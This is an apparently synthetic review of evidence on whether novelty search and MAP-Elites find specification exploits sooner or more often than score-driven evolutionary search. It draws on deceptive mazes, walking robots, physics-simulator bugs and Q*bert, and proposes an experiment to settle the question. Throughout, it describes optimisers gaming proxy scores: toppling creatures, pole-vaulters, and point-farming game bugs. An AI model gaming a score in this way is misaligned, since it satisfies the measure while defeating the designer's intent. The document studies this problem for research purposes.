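# Do novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms find more specification exploits than objective-driven search? The evidence and the missing experiment

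## The question and the two kinds of search

A specification exploit is a behaviour that scores highly on the measure a designer wrote down but fails to do what the designer wanted. Exploits turn up when a program searches through many candidate designs and keeps the ones with the best scores. In a famous example from 1994, Karl Sims used simulated evolution to breed virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Falling turned their potential energy into speed, and some somersaulted, which extended the motion. Sims had to change the simulation so that each body settled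 before he began to reward movement.

Average ground speed is the proxy score, the number that the search receives. The intended objective, which Sims had in mind but had not written into the program, is moving along by the creature's own effort. An exploit does well on the proxy score and badly on the intended objective. A creature that lies still does badly on both, so it is not an exploit. Studying exploits therefore requires measuring the intended objective separately and keeping that measurement hidden from the search, since otherwise it would become part of the proxy score. Lehman and colleagues compare the designer's mistake to confusing a map with the territory, and they think the gap between proxy and intended objective is probably the most common way simulated evolution surprises its users.

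Sims's algorithm was an objective-driven search because it chose which creatures would reproduce by their proxy score alone. Other algorithms reward candidates for being different. Novelty search rewards only difference, while quality-diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites collect many different behaviours and keep the best-scoring example of each. The question is whether these diversity-driven searches find exploits sooner or more often than objective-driven search does. A literature search found no experiment that tested both kinds on the same loopholes and counted what each one found, so the evidence has to come from experiments designed to answer other questions.

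### Three algorithms

All three algorithms below make new candidates by copying an old one and changing the copy at random (a mutation). Each new candidate requires one evaluation, typically one trial in a simulator. The algorithms differ in how they choose which candidates to copy.

The plainest objective-driven search is an evolutionary algorithm on one score:

```
population ← N random candidates, each with its proxy score
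repeat until the budget is spent:
    parents    ← the highest-scoring part of the population
    children   ← mutated copies of the parents
    evaluate each child and record its proxy score
    population ← parents + children
```

Sims typically kept the best fifth of a population of 300, gave the fastest creatures the most offspring, and repeated this for 50 to 100 generations. After the first generation, every creature he tested descended from one that had scored well.

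Novelty search needs some way to tell whether two candidates behave differently. The experimenter supplies a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise what a candidate did, such as the coordinates of the spot where a robot ended up. The possible values of those numbers make up the behaviour space. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of a candidate x as its mean distance in that space from its k nearest neighbours:

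ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours, and dist is whatever measure of behavioural difference suits the task. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, which stores earlier candidates whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they first appeared. Without the archive, the population could return to a region it had already covered, with no record of the first visit.

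```
population ← N random candidates; archive ← empty
repeat until the budget is spent:
    evaluate each candidate and record its behaviour descriptor
    novelty    ← mean distance to the k nearest neighbours
                 in population + archive
    archive    ← archive + candidates with novelty above the threshold
    population ← mutated copies of the most novel candidates
```

No line of this procedure reads the proxy score.

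MAP-Elites does use the objective, but only to compare candidates with similar behaviour. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) divide the behaviour space into cells. The archive keeps at most one candidate per cell, the highest-scoring one found so far, and the algorithm selects parents from this archive.

```
archive ← empty grid of cells
place G random candidates in their cells, keeping the best in each
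repeat until the budget is spent:
    parent ← the occupant of a filled cell, chosen at random
    child  ← a mutated copy of the parent
    evaluate the child: proxy score and behaviour descriptor
    if the child's cell is empty, or its occupant scores lower:
        the child takes the cell
```

A slow creature stays in this archive until a faster one lands in its cell, even if creatures in other cells are much faster. *Quality Diversity* (2016), a study of this family of algorithms, treats all parts of the behaviour space as equally important and puts diversity before quality. The algorithm cannot aim for a particular cell, because it works by mutating designs, and a new design's behaviour is known only after it is evaluated. Some cells are never filled, either because no design can produce the behaviour they represent or because the search never finds one that does.

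### Where the evaluations go

A small imaginary version of Sims's problem illustrates the difference. The behaviour descriptor has two numbers, a creature's height at the start and how often it pushes against the ground. Each is divided into three ranges, which gives nine cells. The table shows the highest ground speed, in metres per second, that any creature in each cell can reach.

| Height at start | No pushes | A few pushes | Many pushes |
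|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tall | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The right-hand column holds the creatures that Sims wanted. The exploits are the tall creature that topples (1.2) and the tall creature that kicks off and somersaults (1.4), both faster than any creature that walks. Suppose also that the search starts with short creatures that never push, and that one mutation moves a creature by at most one cell, up, down or sideways.

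Objective-driven search evaluates the neighbours of its starting cell, which score 0.5 below and 0.4 to the right, and selects the taller body below. The next two cells down score 1.2 and 1.4. Two or three good mutations are enough to reach an exploit. The search then uses nearly all of its remaining evaluations to make slightly better somersaulters, and it may never produce a body that walks as intended.

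Novelty search also reaches the tall creatures. If the rows and columns are each numbered 1 to 3 and k = 3, the first tall faller has a novelty of 2, because its three nearest neighbours are all still in the starting cell, two rows away. That novelty is high enough for it to become a parent. Once three other fallers have landed in the same cell, the next one has a novelty of 0, whatever its speed, and the search moves on. It can return later. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests that novelty search pushes candidates first into unexplored regions and then back into explored ones, because the density of candidates is never perfectly even. Over a long run, the search spends about as much effort on fallers as on other creatures.

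MAP-Elites also spreads out, but it keeps the best solution it has found in each cell. Once all nine cells are occupied, two in every nine parents are fallers, and a faster faller always replaces a slower one in the same cell. The exploit therefore gets a steady minority of the search budget and keeps improving, while the walkers keep improving in their own column.

The outcome changes if medium-height creatures that push little or not at all go nowhere and score 0.05 instead of 0.5. Objective-driven search then turns right instead of down, climbs from 0.4 to 1.0, and settles on a creature that really walks, which is the outcome Sims would have liked. It stops there because every path to the tall creatures first leads through lower scores. The proxy score is now deceptive, because following it upward leads away from the highest score available. Novelty search proceeds as before, since it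 doesn't use the scores. MAP-Elites gives each of the low-scoring medium-height creatures a cell, breeds from them, and eventually reaches the tall ones. Objective-driven search would probably find the exploit first with the original scores, but it may not find it at all with the new ones.

Experiments support the part of this that concerns coverage. Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that optimised a single score, a variant of novelty search that adds local competition on the score, and independent random sampling. The candidates were small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The descriptor was a network's connection cost and modularity, divided into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, and each algorithm got 20 runs with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled the most cells, and random sampling came second.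 Mouret and Clune think the single-score algorithm filled fewer cells than random sampling because it breeds from the best candidates found so far. More surprisingly, MAP-Elites also found higher top scores than the single-score algorithm, probably because the retina task is deceptive. Mouret and Clune call the paper an early draft with preliminary data, and the experiment did not study exploits. Still, it weakens the assumption that searching for a high score is always the quickest way to find one, which matters here because a high score is one of the two things that make an exploit.

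All of this depends on the descriptor. If the experimenter in the imaginary case had described creatures only by where they came to rest, a faller and a walker that stopped at the same spot would have counted as the same behaviour. Novelty search would not have counted whichever came second as new, and MAP-Elites would have put both in one cell and kept only the faster one, the faller. *Quality Diversity* calls a descriptor aligned when finding new behaviours also tends to lead to higher scores. If the descriptor is aligned with the proxy score, even a search that ignores the score tends towards high-scoring behaviours, some of which may be exploits.

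### Why the expectations conflict

Diversity-driven search might find more exploits because it visits more of the behaviour space, and loopholes are scattered across that space in places the designer did not think of. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar argument about faults in trained agents. Novelty search looks like a promising way to explore there because the only thing to maximise is a pass-or-fail verdict, which gives a search no direction to follow. On the other hand, objective-driven search might find more exploits because it selects for high proxy scores, which exploits have by definition. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the real goal, in which case objective-driven search may well find the loophole first. Nothing keeps a search that ignores the score near a loophole. *Sparse Reward Exploration via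 Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) notes that novelty search cannot make use of rewards it comes across, and *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) notes that, when close to an optimum, it does not always move towards it before exhausting the rest of the space. Novelty search might thus produce a clumsy fall that scores 0.7 and never refine it into one that outscores the walkers.

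Lehman and Stanley use the example of a two-legged robot that should learn to walk. An objective function may reward the robot that falls the farthest, and the search then gets stuck on better and better falls. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but after a few of them, the only way left to be new is not to fall immediately. On this account, both searches find falling early, but objective-driven search keeps producing falls for longer. That would greatly affect how many of a run's candidates are exploits, but perhaps hardly affect when the first one appears.

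*AI Finds A Way* (2026), the most recent survey of the subject, reports that different optimisation methods, including both learning and evolutionary algorithms, have arrived at similar exploits. It concludes that reward hacking (a common name for the same phenomenon) is not specific to any one algorithm. This makes it implausible that only one kind of search finds exploits, but it doesn't establish how often each kind finds them.

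### Sooner, and more often

"Sooner" refers to the time to first exploit, which is how much of its budget a run has spent, in evaluations for instance, before it first evaluates an exploit. "More often" could mean the share of runs that find at least one exploit or the number of distinct exploits that a run finds. One algorithm can find exploits sooner while the other finds them more often. Suppose objective-driven search finds the toppling creature after about 2,000 evaluations in eight runs out of ten, and finds no other exploit. MAP-Elites needs 10,000 evaluations to find it but does so in all ten runs, and each run finds four different exploits. MAP-Elites then found exploits more often in both senses, but reporting only that it "finds more exploits" would leave out that objective-driven search found one sooner. Lehman and Stanley report the equivalent quantities separately for ordinary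 goals, giving both the number of runs that reached the goal and the number of evaluations the runs needed.

Counting exploiting candidates would be even worse. Once objective-driven search finds one fall that scores well, it will fill thousands of evaluations with near-copies of it, so the count would measure how often the search repeated an exploit rather than how many different ones it found.

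Another difficulty with pure novelty search is that it can produce an exploit that nobody notices. The candidate gets no reward for its score, so it doesn't take over the population and may be gone a few generations later. Lehman and Stanley describe the same problem with ordinary goals. Because novelty search does not aim at the goal, the experimenter must check every individual against the goal criteria to know when to stop. To detect exploits, somebody has to compute the proxy score that the search ignored and also measure the intended objective. Computing the proxy score often takes little extra computation. For example, the pseudocode in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* adds up every candidate's rewards in each generation even though novelty decides which candidates survive.

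The final archive can omit exploits that the search found. Novelty search admits candidates to its archive for being unusual, so a record-breaking faller that behaves much like an earlier, slower one may never enter it. In MAP-Elites, a faster walker can replace an exploit in the same cell. Measuring the time to first exploit therefore requires a log of every candidate in order of evaluation, scored the same way for every algorithm. Mouret and Clune did part of this for the three algorithms they compared with MAP-Elites, by recording every candidate, sorting the candidates into cells afterwards, and keeping the best one in each.

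## Deceptive mazes measure time to the goal, not to an exploit

Mazes are the usual test for novelty search, and much of the evidence comparing it directly with objective-driven search comes from them. Lehman and Stanley set the pattern in their 2011 article, where they ran both kinds of search on the same simulated robot with the same budget. They measured how long each search took to reach the designer's goal, and novelty search was much faster. Because they measured time to that goal, the result bears on exploits only by analogy.

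### The original experiment

The robot has a fixed time to get from a starting point to a goal in a two-dimensional maze. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. Four radar sensors each cover one slice of the robot's surroundings and fire when the goal is in that slice. A small neural network converts these readings into two forces, one that turns the robot and one that pushes it forward. The search looks for a network that drives the robot to the goal and doesn't plan a route.

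Both searches used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The settings were identical except for the number that decided which networks reproduced. Objective-driven search used

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its behaviour descriptor. A maze counted as solved once a robot finished within five units of the goal.

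The distance to the goal takes no account of walls. A robot at the end of a blind alley may be very close to the goal but separated from it by a wall, while a robot halfway along the only open route is farther away and scores worse, so objective-driven search breeds from the robot in the blind alley. In their book chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) blame such deception on the objective function, not the algorithm. They also give a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time. Under that definition, objective-driven search does badly on deceptive problems almost by definition, so a maze's layout is a better guide to how deceptive it is.

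Lehman and Stanley used two maps. The medium map has blind alleys that the robot has to weave between. On the hard map, the search must pass through areas with much lower scores before it can find the goal. Each algorithm got 40 runs per map and at most 250,000 evaluations per run.

On the medium map, both searches succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and objective-driven search 56,334, about three times as many. On the hard map, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, after 35,109 evaluations on average, and objective-driven search succeeded in only three. Lehman and Stanley also ran a control that chose parents at random, which solved the medium map in 21 runs and the hard map in four. Choosing parents by score was therefore no better than random selection on the hard map.

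### How well the result holds up

Two later studies ran the same comparison with new code and harder maps. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) kept NEAT and the original robot and gave each algorithm 100 runs per map. On the hard map, novelty search found the goal in 93 runs, and objective-driven search did far worse. Objective-driven search never solved either of two new maps with longer, more winding routes. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) used a robot that has four rangefinders and moves up, down, left or right, and replaced NEAT with a simpler algorithm that adds random noise to the weights of a fixed network. It also combined features of the medium and hard maps into a "super-hard" one.

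| Study | Map | Most evaluations per run | Solved by objective-driven search | Solved by novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley | Medium | 250,000 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Lehman and Stanley | Hard | 250,000 | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Gravina and colleagues | Very hard | 250,000 | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Gravina and colleagues | Extremely hard | 250,000 | 0 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
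| Herel and colleagues | Medium | 300,000 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Herel and colleagues | Hard | 300,000 | 0 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Herel and colleagues | Super-hard | 300,000 | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

Novelty search outperformed objective-driven search in all of these experiments, but the size of its advantage varied. It solved the hard map in 98% of runs in the original experiment and in 46% of runs in the 2022 one, even though the later runs had a slightly larger budget. The robot, the network and the way of making mutations all differed, and any of these differences could explain the lower success rate.

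The failure rate also depends on the evaluation budget. On the medium map, Gravina and colleagues stopped each run after 75,000 evaluations, and objective-driven search failed in 29 of 100 runs. It never failed on that map in the original experiment, which allowed more than three times as many evaluations. Some of those original runs must have needed well over 75,000 evaluations, because the average was 56,334 with a standard deviation of 48,705.

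Average times are hard to compare because the papers seem to treat failed runs differently. On the hard map, Gravina and colleagues report an average of 73,643 evaluations for objective-driven search. This is just under the limit, which suggests that they counted each failed run as if it had reached the goal at the limit. Lehman and Stanley averaged only the successful runs. Neither average measures how long objective-driven search would have needed to reach the goal.

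All of these maps came from researchers who wanted deceptive mazes. For a broader sample, Lehman and Stanley randomly generated 360 mazes across a range of shortest-path lengths, with four mazes at each length. They ran each algorithm ten times per maze. In these runs, a small evolved program controlled the robot instead of a neural network. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than objective-driven search. Both got worse as the paths got longer, and neither reliably solved many mazes with a shortest path above 80 squares.

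Gravina and colleagues generated 60 mazes and ran each algorithm 50 times on each. Novelty search succeeded more often than objective-driven search on 40% of the mazes, less often on 15%, and equally often on the rest. Its lead was much smaller than on the hand-drawn maps. Some of the generated mazes were easy enough that the algorithms did about equally well during the first 20,000 evaluations.

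Novelty search's results might also depend on a lucky choice of settings. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen varied these settings on six mazes in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), with 30 runs per maze for each combination. They tried numbers of neighbours from 1 to 199 with no archive, an archive that stored the most novel candidates, and an archive that stored candidates at random. The original value of 15 neighbours was the best or close to it with every type of archive. The random archive was the best overall. The only really bad choice was to drop the archive and average over the whole population. How fast the archive grew made no significant difference. Novelty search did best with somewhat lower mutation rates than objective-driven search did.

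So moderate changes to these settings do not overturn the result, but changing the shape of the behaviour space can. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard map, which let the robot wander off into empty space. In 100 runs each, novelty search solved this open maze five times and objective-driven search twice, which is not a significant difference. The robot could always stop at a new spot outside the maze, and it could get there without any skill at getting around walls. An exploit that takes up a tiny part of a very large behaviour space could be just as hard for novelty search to find.

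### Did both sides have the same information?

Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, object to this style of comparison. Suppose one robot stops 40 units to the left of the goal and another stops 40 units to the right. Objective-driven search receives the same score for both, while novelty search receives their coordinates and treats them as very different because they are 80 units apart. Combining everything into one score discards information that could have kept the population varied, so novelty search may win because it has more information, whether or not rewarding difference itself helps.

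Lehman and Stanley called their comparison fair because both algorithms used only the robot's final position, although in the same article's walking-robot experiment novelty search also used the robot's position at each second. One of their side experiments bears on the objection. They ran novelty search on the hard map with the proxy score as the only behaviour descriptor, so it had the same single number to work with as objective-driven search. Its successes fell from 39 runs in 40 to 11. Objective-driven search succeeded in three or four (the article gives both figures). The remaining difference is statistically significant, but not very secure with so few successes. On these numbers, most but not all of novelty search's lead on the hard map depends on access to the robot's final position.

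Boldi and Spector think the fair opponent is an algorithm that pursues several objectives at once, and they describe how to build one for any task. A neural network first compresses records of behaviour into a few measures m₁ to mₙ. A second step finds weights that make the weighted sum of the measures match the proxy score:

f ≈ w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

The quality-diversity algorithm gets the measures as its descriptor, and it also gets the true score. The algorithm it is compared with gets each weighted measure (w₁m₁, w₂m₂ and so on) as a separate objective. Both work from nearly the same information if a weighted sum of the measures can approximate the score. Boldi and Spector admit that this is a large assumption, and they did not run the comparison.

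*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023), a follow-up, did produce results with a simpler way of splitting the score. It divided each task's space into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the reward earned in each region as a separate objective. These parts add up to the original score, so the designer has asked for nothing new. Parents were then chosen by lexicase selection, which shuffles the objectives for each parent, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first one, keeps the best of those on the next, and so on until one candidate is left or the objectives run out. A robot that does unusually well in one corner of the maze can therefore become a parent even if its total score is poor.

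They compared this with MAP-Elites on three tasks, with ten runs per algorithm and the same number of evaluations. In the knight's tour, a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once, and the score is the number of squares it visits before it breaks a rule. The task is deceptive because a path that covers 63 squares may look nothing like one that covers all 64. Lexicase selection with 16 or 64 objectives found longer tours than MAP-Elites. In a deceptive maze based on Lehman and Stanley's, every method except the one that used the undivided score reached the best possible score, and the versions that split the score reached it faster than MAP-Elites. Splitting the score by time, with a separate objective for each part of the trial, worked about as well in the maze as splitting it by place.

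The third task was a non-deceptive maze that scored robots only on how little energy they used. It tested how many places they could reach while using little energy. With 64 regions, lexicase selection also beat MAP-Elites here, measured by the summed score of all the cells it filled. The advantage depended on how the score was split, and Boldi and colleagues say that splitting it in a way unrelated to the robot's position may lead to poor exploration.

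Ten runs is a small sample, and the results are curves of average performance, not counts of successful runs. The comparison also didn't include novelty search. The title overstates the case a little, since lexicase selection is known to keep populations diverse as a side effect. The maze result does show that a search can overcome deception without measuring behavioural difference, as long as it has more information than a single total score. That weakens any general claim that diversity-driven search is needed to overcome a misleading score. It is weaker evidence about search on a single score, which still failed the deceptive maze.

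### Would an exploit behave like the goal?

Distance to the goal is a poor guide to the route through a deceptive maze, but a robot that reaches the goal still gets the highest possible score and does what the designer wanted. Every success in the table above is therefore an ordinary solution rather than an exploit.

The robot stuck in a blind alley is a closer match. On the hard map, objective-driven search in the experiments by Gravina and colleagues reached a score of about 260 out of 300 almost immediately and then stopped improving. A score of 260 means that the robot failed but ended only 40 units from the goal, on a map 200 units wide. Whether this is an exploit depends on what counts as a high score. Judged by speed alone, Sims's fallers looked like the best creatures. The stuck robot still scores less than one that gets out, so most people would say only that the search got stuck.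 But if a score of 250 counted as high, objective-driven search would look very good at finding exploits in the same runs where it looks bad at solving mazes.

The maze results can still apply to exploits, because neither algorithm's search depends on whether the designer wants the behaviour it finds. If an exploit were behind a stretch of low scores, like the goal on the hard map, then going by the success counts, novelty search would find it in most runs and objective-driven search hardly ever. This assumes that the behaviour descriptor distinguishes the exploit from ordinary behaviour, and that the behaviour space is bounded, unlike in the maze with the missing walls.

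An exploit could just as well be in the blind alley. The slope of the score would then lead objective-driven search straight to it, and the early jump to 260 suggests it would get there almost at once. Novelty search also visits blind alleys, since each is a new place to stop, so the maze results don't show which search would reach the exploit first. Objective-driven search would probably stay there longer, though, as with the falling two-legged robots.

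Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that the slope matters in this way. One variant they tested gives no novelty reward to the lower-scoring half of the population, so selection depends partly on the score. It did better than pure novelty search on the two less deceptive mazes, where the score is a roughly correct guide, and worse on two highly deceptive ones. The methods that succeeded most often across all six mazes weighted both novelty and the score. For finding exploits, that would favour something closer to a quality-diversity algorithm, though the experiment did not include MAP-Elites.

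The evidence that objective-driven search clearly beats novelty search is much weaker. The closest result is that it had more successes on 15% of the generated mazes. A difference of one run was enough to count, so some of those mazes may be there by chance. On the original medium map, which objective-driven search could solve every time, novelty search was still three times faster. Objective-driven search probably has the advantage when an exploit lies directly on the objective's slope, but the maze results only give a reason to expect this and don't measure it.

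In the energy maze, following the score leads to something very like an exploit. A robot that stands still uses no energy and gets the best possible score, which would be a clear exploit if the designer had wanted the robot to go somewhere. Boldi and colleagues report that all the algorithms reached the top score very quickly, and they take this as a sign that the task is not deceptive. Standing still did no harm in their experiment, because they wanted low-energy ways of reaching many different places and standing still fills only one cell. When a loophole is this easy to reach, the time to first exploit may hardly differ between algorithms.

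To test for exploits in a maze, an experimenter would have to add a way for the robot to score at least as well as it would at the goal without getting there, such as a patch of floor where the program records a distance of zero. A separate check, hidden from the search, would have to record whether the robot reached the goal. The patch would need to be in a blind alley for some runs and behind a stretch of low scores for others, because using a single position would largely decide in advance which kind of search won. Runs would also have to continue after a robot reaches the goal. The original experiment stopped at that point, so a search that solved the maze early would have had no further chance to find the patch.

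## Robot locomotion and Atari games: exploits reported without a comparison

Some of the best-known specification exploits come from walking robots and video games. Walking robots are also a common test for comparing search algorithms, but those comparisons measured how far or how fast the robots travelled. Most of the exploits come from projects that ran only one kind of search.

### Comparisons on walking robots

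After the mazes, Lehman and Stanley compared the same two algorithms on a simulated two-legged robot. Each hip turns in two directions and each knee in one, and the feet are spheres. The only inputs to the neural network that controls the robot are whether each foot is touching the ground, so no input indicates that the robot is tipping over. A trial lasts 15 simulated seconds and ends early if the robot falls. Objective-driven search scored each robot by the square of the distance it travelled, while novelty search compared robots by the position of their centre of mass at each second.

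Each algorithm had 50 runs. Robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from objective-driven search. The longest distance was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with objective-driven search. Only three objective-driven runs produced a robot that travelled more than four metres.

Lehman and Stanley also looked at how the robots moved, which comes closer to counting exploits. More than 40% of the objective-driven runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty search runs found a regular stepping gait. A robot that lunges forward and drops gains distance without really walking, much like Sims's fallers. Good walkers outscore it, so whether a lunge is an exploit depends on how high a score must be to count as one, as it did for the robot in the blind alley. If lunges count, objective-driven search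 ended on one roughly twice as often as novelty search. It probably didn't find one sooner, since random controllers tend to fall.

Novelty search may not always do better on this kind of task. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student paper inspired by this experiment, reports that NEAT with an ordinary score beat novelty search by a substantial margin in all of its own tests. A course project doesn't outweigh an experiment with 50 runs per algorithm, but the ranking could well depend on details of the robot and the task.

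Neither of those experiments included a quality-diversity algorithm, but *Quality and Diversity in Evolutionary Modular Robotics* (Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues, 2020) compared one, MAP-Elites, directly with objective-driven search. The robots consisted of up to 20 blocks, some rigid and some with a motorised joint, and each search had to design both the body and its movements. The score was the straight-line distance from start to finish. After a preliminary search for its best mutation and crossover settings, each algorithm got 30 runs of 100,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites used the numbers of rigid and moving blocks as its behaviour descriptor. A third algorithm, NSGA-II, treated distance and two measures of difference between bodies as separate objectives.

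Objective-driven search improved faster at first, but by the end its best robots were not significantly different from those of MAP-Elites, whose results varied less from run to run. NSGA-II finished slightly behind both. In almost every run, MAP-Elites found robots with nearly every possible combination of block counts, while objective-driven search concentrated on a few body types.

If exploits behaved like other high-scoring designs, objective-driven search would tend to find one sooner, and MAP-Elites would find them more reliably and in a wider range of bodies. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment couldn't test it on the most obvious exploit, scoring distance by falling over. Nordmoen and colleagues had already prevented that by starting to measure distance only after a delay. Sims had used much the same fix in 1994.

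Researchers could easily restore the loophole by removing the delay. The descriptor would help identify exploits, because a robot with no moving blocks can't walk, and any distance it covers must come from toppling or a simulator error. These robots would have their own cells, so MAP-Elites would keep breeding from them even if walkers went much farther.

The third comparison used a six-legged robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a large stock of different gaits, so that a robot with a broken leg could quickly find one that still worked. A gait has 36 adjustable parameters, and its score is how far the simulated robot moves forward in five seconds. The descriptor is the proportion of time each foot touches the ground. With five possible values for each of six feet, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

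Cully and colleagues ran MAP-Elites and independent random sampling eight times each. After a million evaluations, MAP-Elites had filled 68% of the cells and random sampling 38%. After 20 million, the figures were 83% and 55%. The gaits that MAP-Elites stored averaged 0.22 metres per second, compared with 0.06 for random sampling, and the fastest reached 0.40, compared with 0.21.

This comparison didn't include an objective-driven search, so it can't show whether MAP-Elites would find exploits sooner than such a search. It does show why coverage alone is a poor measure of how well a search finds exploits. Random sampling reached more than half of the cells, but most of what it found there was slow, so it might find only a weak version of any exploit in those cells.

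### Exploits in physics simulators

Lehman and colleagues recount that Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally the search produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

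Krcah then changed the score to measure how far from the ground the block that started lowest got during the trial. Standing still no longer earned a high score, but some new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The block that had started lowest ended up far above the ground, although the creature never jumped.

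The numbers looked like a breakthrough, and the exploit became clear only from watching the creatures. Krcah's revised score still favored tall bodies, because a longer pole swings its foot higher. Objective-driven search could therefore reach both the towers and the pole-vaulters fairly smoothly, improving the score one block at a time. Lehman and colleagues describe his scores but don't name his algorithm or say how many runs produced either exploit.

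The soft robots of Nick Cheney and his colleagues exploited an error in the physics simulator. A physics simulator calculates motion in small time steps, and larger steps save computation but lose accuracy. This one used larger steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots of only a few cells, and the steps were then so large that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robot energy with no physical source, and it vibrated across the floor. To stop this, the researchers raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

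The account doesn't name the search algorithm here either, but it suggests how much the descriptor could matter. If MAP-Elites sorted robots by size, as in the modular-robot experiment, it would keep tiny bodies in the archive in every run, even if they initially scored poorly. If it sorted them only by the path they took, it would not reserve places for tiny bodies.

Sims's objective-driven search had produced similar exploits in swimming and jumping. Some of his swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the calculated motion built up and propelled them at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

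The best-known surprise from MAP-Elites in this field is that the six-legged robot can walk without any of its feet touching the ground. One cell in the archive was for such gaits, but the team thought they were impossible and expected it to stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any contact before the flip didn't count.

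Lehman and colleagues seem right to class this as a legitimate solution. The designers wanted fast gaits that used the feet in different ways, for use after damage, and walking without the feet is one such gait. It surprised the team but met the intended objective. Counting it as an exploit would make MAP-Elites look more prone to exploits than this case shows.

The same posture could have become an exploit on the physical robot, which estimated its own progress with a camera. Cully and colleagues found that when damage made the robot flip over, the estimate could be wrong by several metres in either direction. A robot on its back might therefore have scored highly for a distance it never travelled. The researchers prevented this by treating every reading below zero or above two metres as zero.

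In another MAP-Elites case, Ecarlat and colleagues searched for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around. MAP-Elites found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open, after which the gripper held the box firmly and the arm could carry it. This defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper, but the arm still did the written task of moving the box to many places. The behavior is an exploit only if the intended objective included leaving the gripper out of use.

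### Two bugs in Q*bert

A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm, to train a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. The network chose moves from the screen image. The algorithm repeatedly made random changes to the network's weights and built on the changes that earned the best game scores. This was objective-driven search with the game score as the proxy, and Lehman and colleagues report that it found two bugs.

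In one exploit, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it instead of finishing the first level. The player earns points for the enemy without losing a life, so it can repeat this until the trial reaches its limit of 100,000 frames.

The other bug was new even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version. If the player completes the first level through a particular sequence of moves, the game doesn't advance to the next level. The platforms start to blink, and the player collects a huge number of points while moving around more or less aimlessly. The exploit raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter stops at 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

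Players can reach this second bug only by finishing the first level, so a search that improves at normal play also gets closer to the bug. The score is therefore not deceptive at that stage. Novelty search could also reach the bug if its descriptor measured progress through the level.

The Q\*bert bug also gives reason to doubt that objective-driven search finds only simple loopholes. A fairly basic algorithm found this bug, which decades of play had not brought to the developers' attention. But the report doesn't give the number of runs for either bug, so it isn't clear whether the evolution strategy found them regularly or in one lucky run. It also doesn't describe a diversity-driven search on the same game. Go-Explore, which archives the game states it visits and returns to them to explore further, would be a natural choice for that comparison.

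### Counting the stories in the 2018 collection

Most of these exploits come from Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection. The exploits are in two of the collection's four groups of stories: scores that failed to capture what the researchers wanted, and bugs in software or hardware. These two groups cover 15 research projects, counting each project once however many exploits it produced. Counting how many of the stories involve each kind of search would not give reliable evidence about which kind finds more exploits.

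| How the search chose parents | Projects | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| By a score | 10 | Sims's creatures, Krcah's jumpers, program repair, lens design, carbon structures, underground rock layers, tic-tac-toe, aircraft braking, Q\*bert, a robot arm with a dead motor |
| MAP-Elites | 1 | The robot arm with a disabled gripper |
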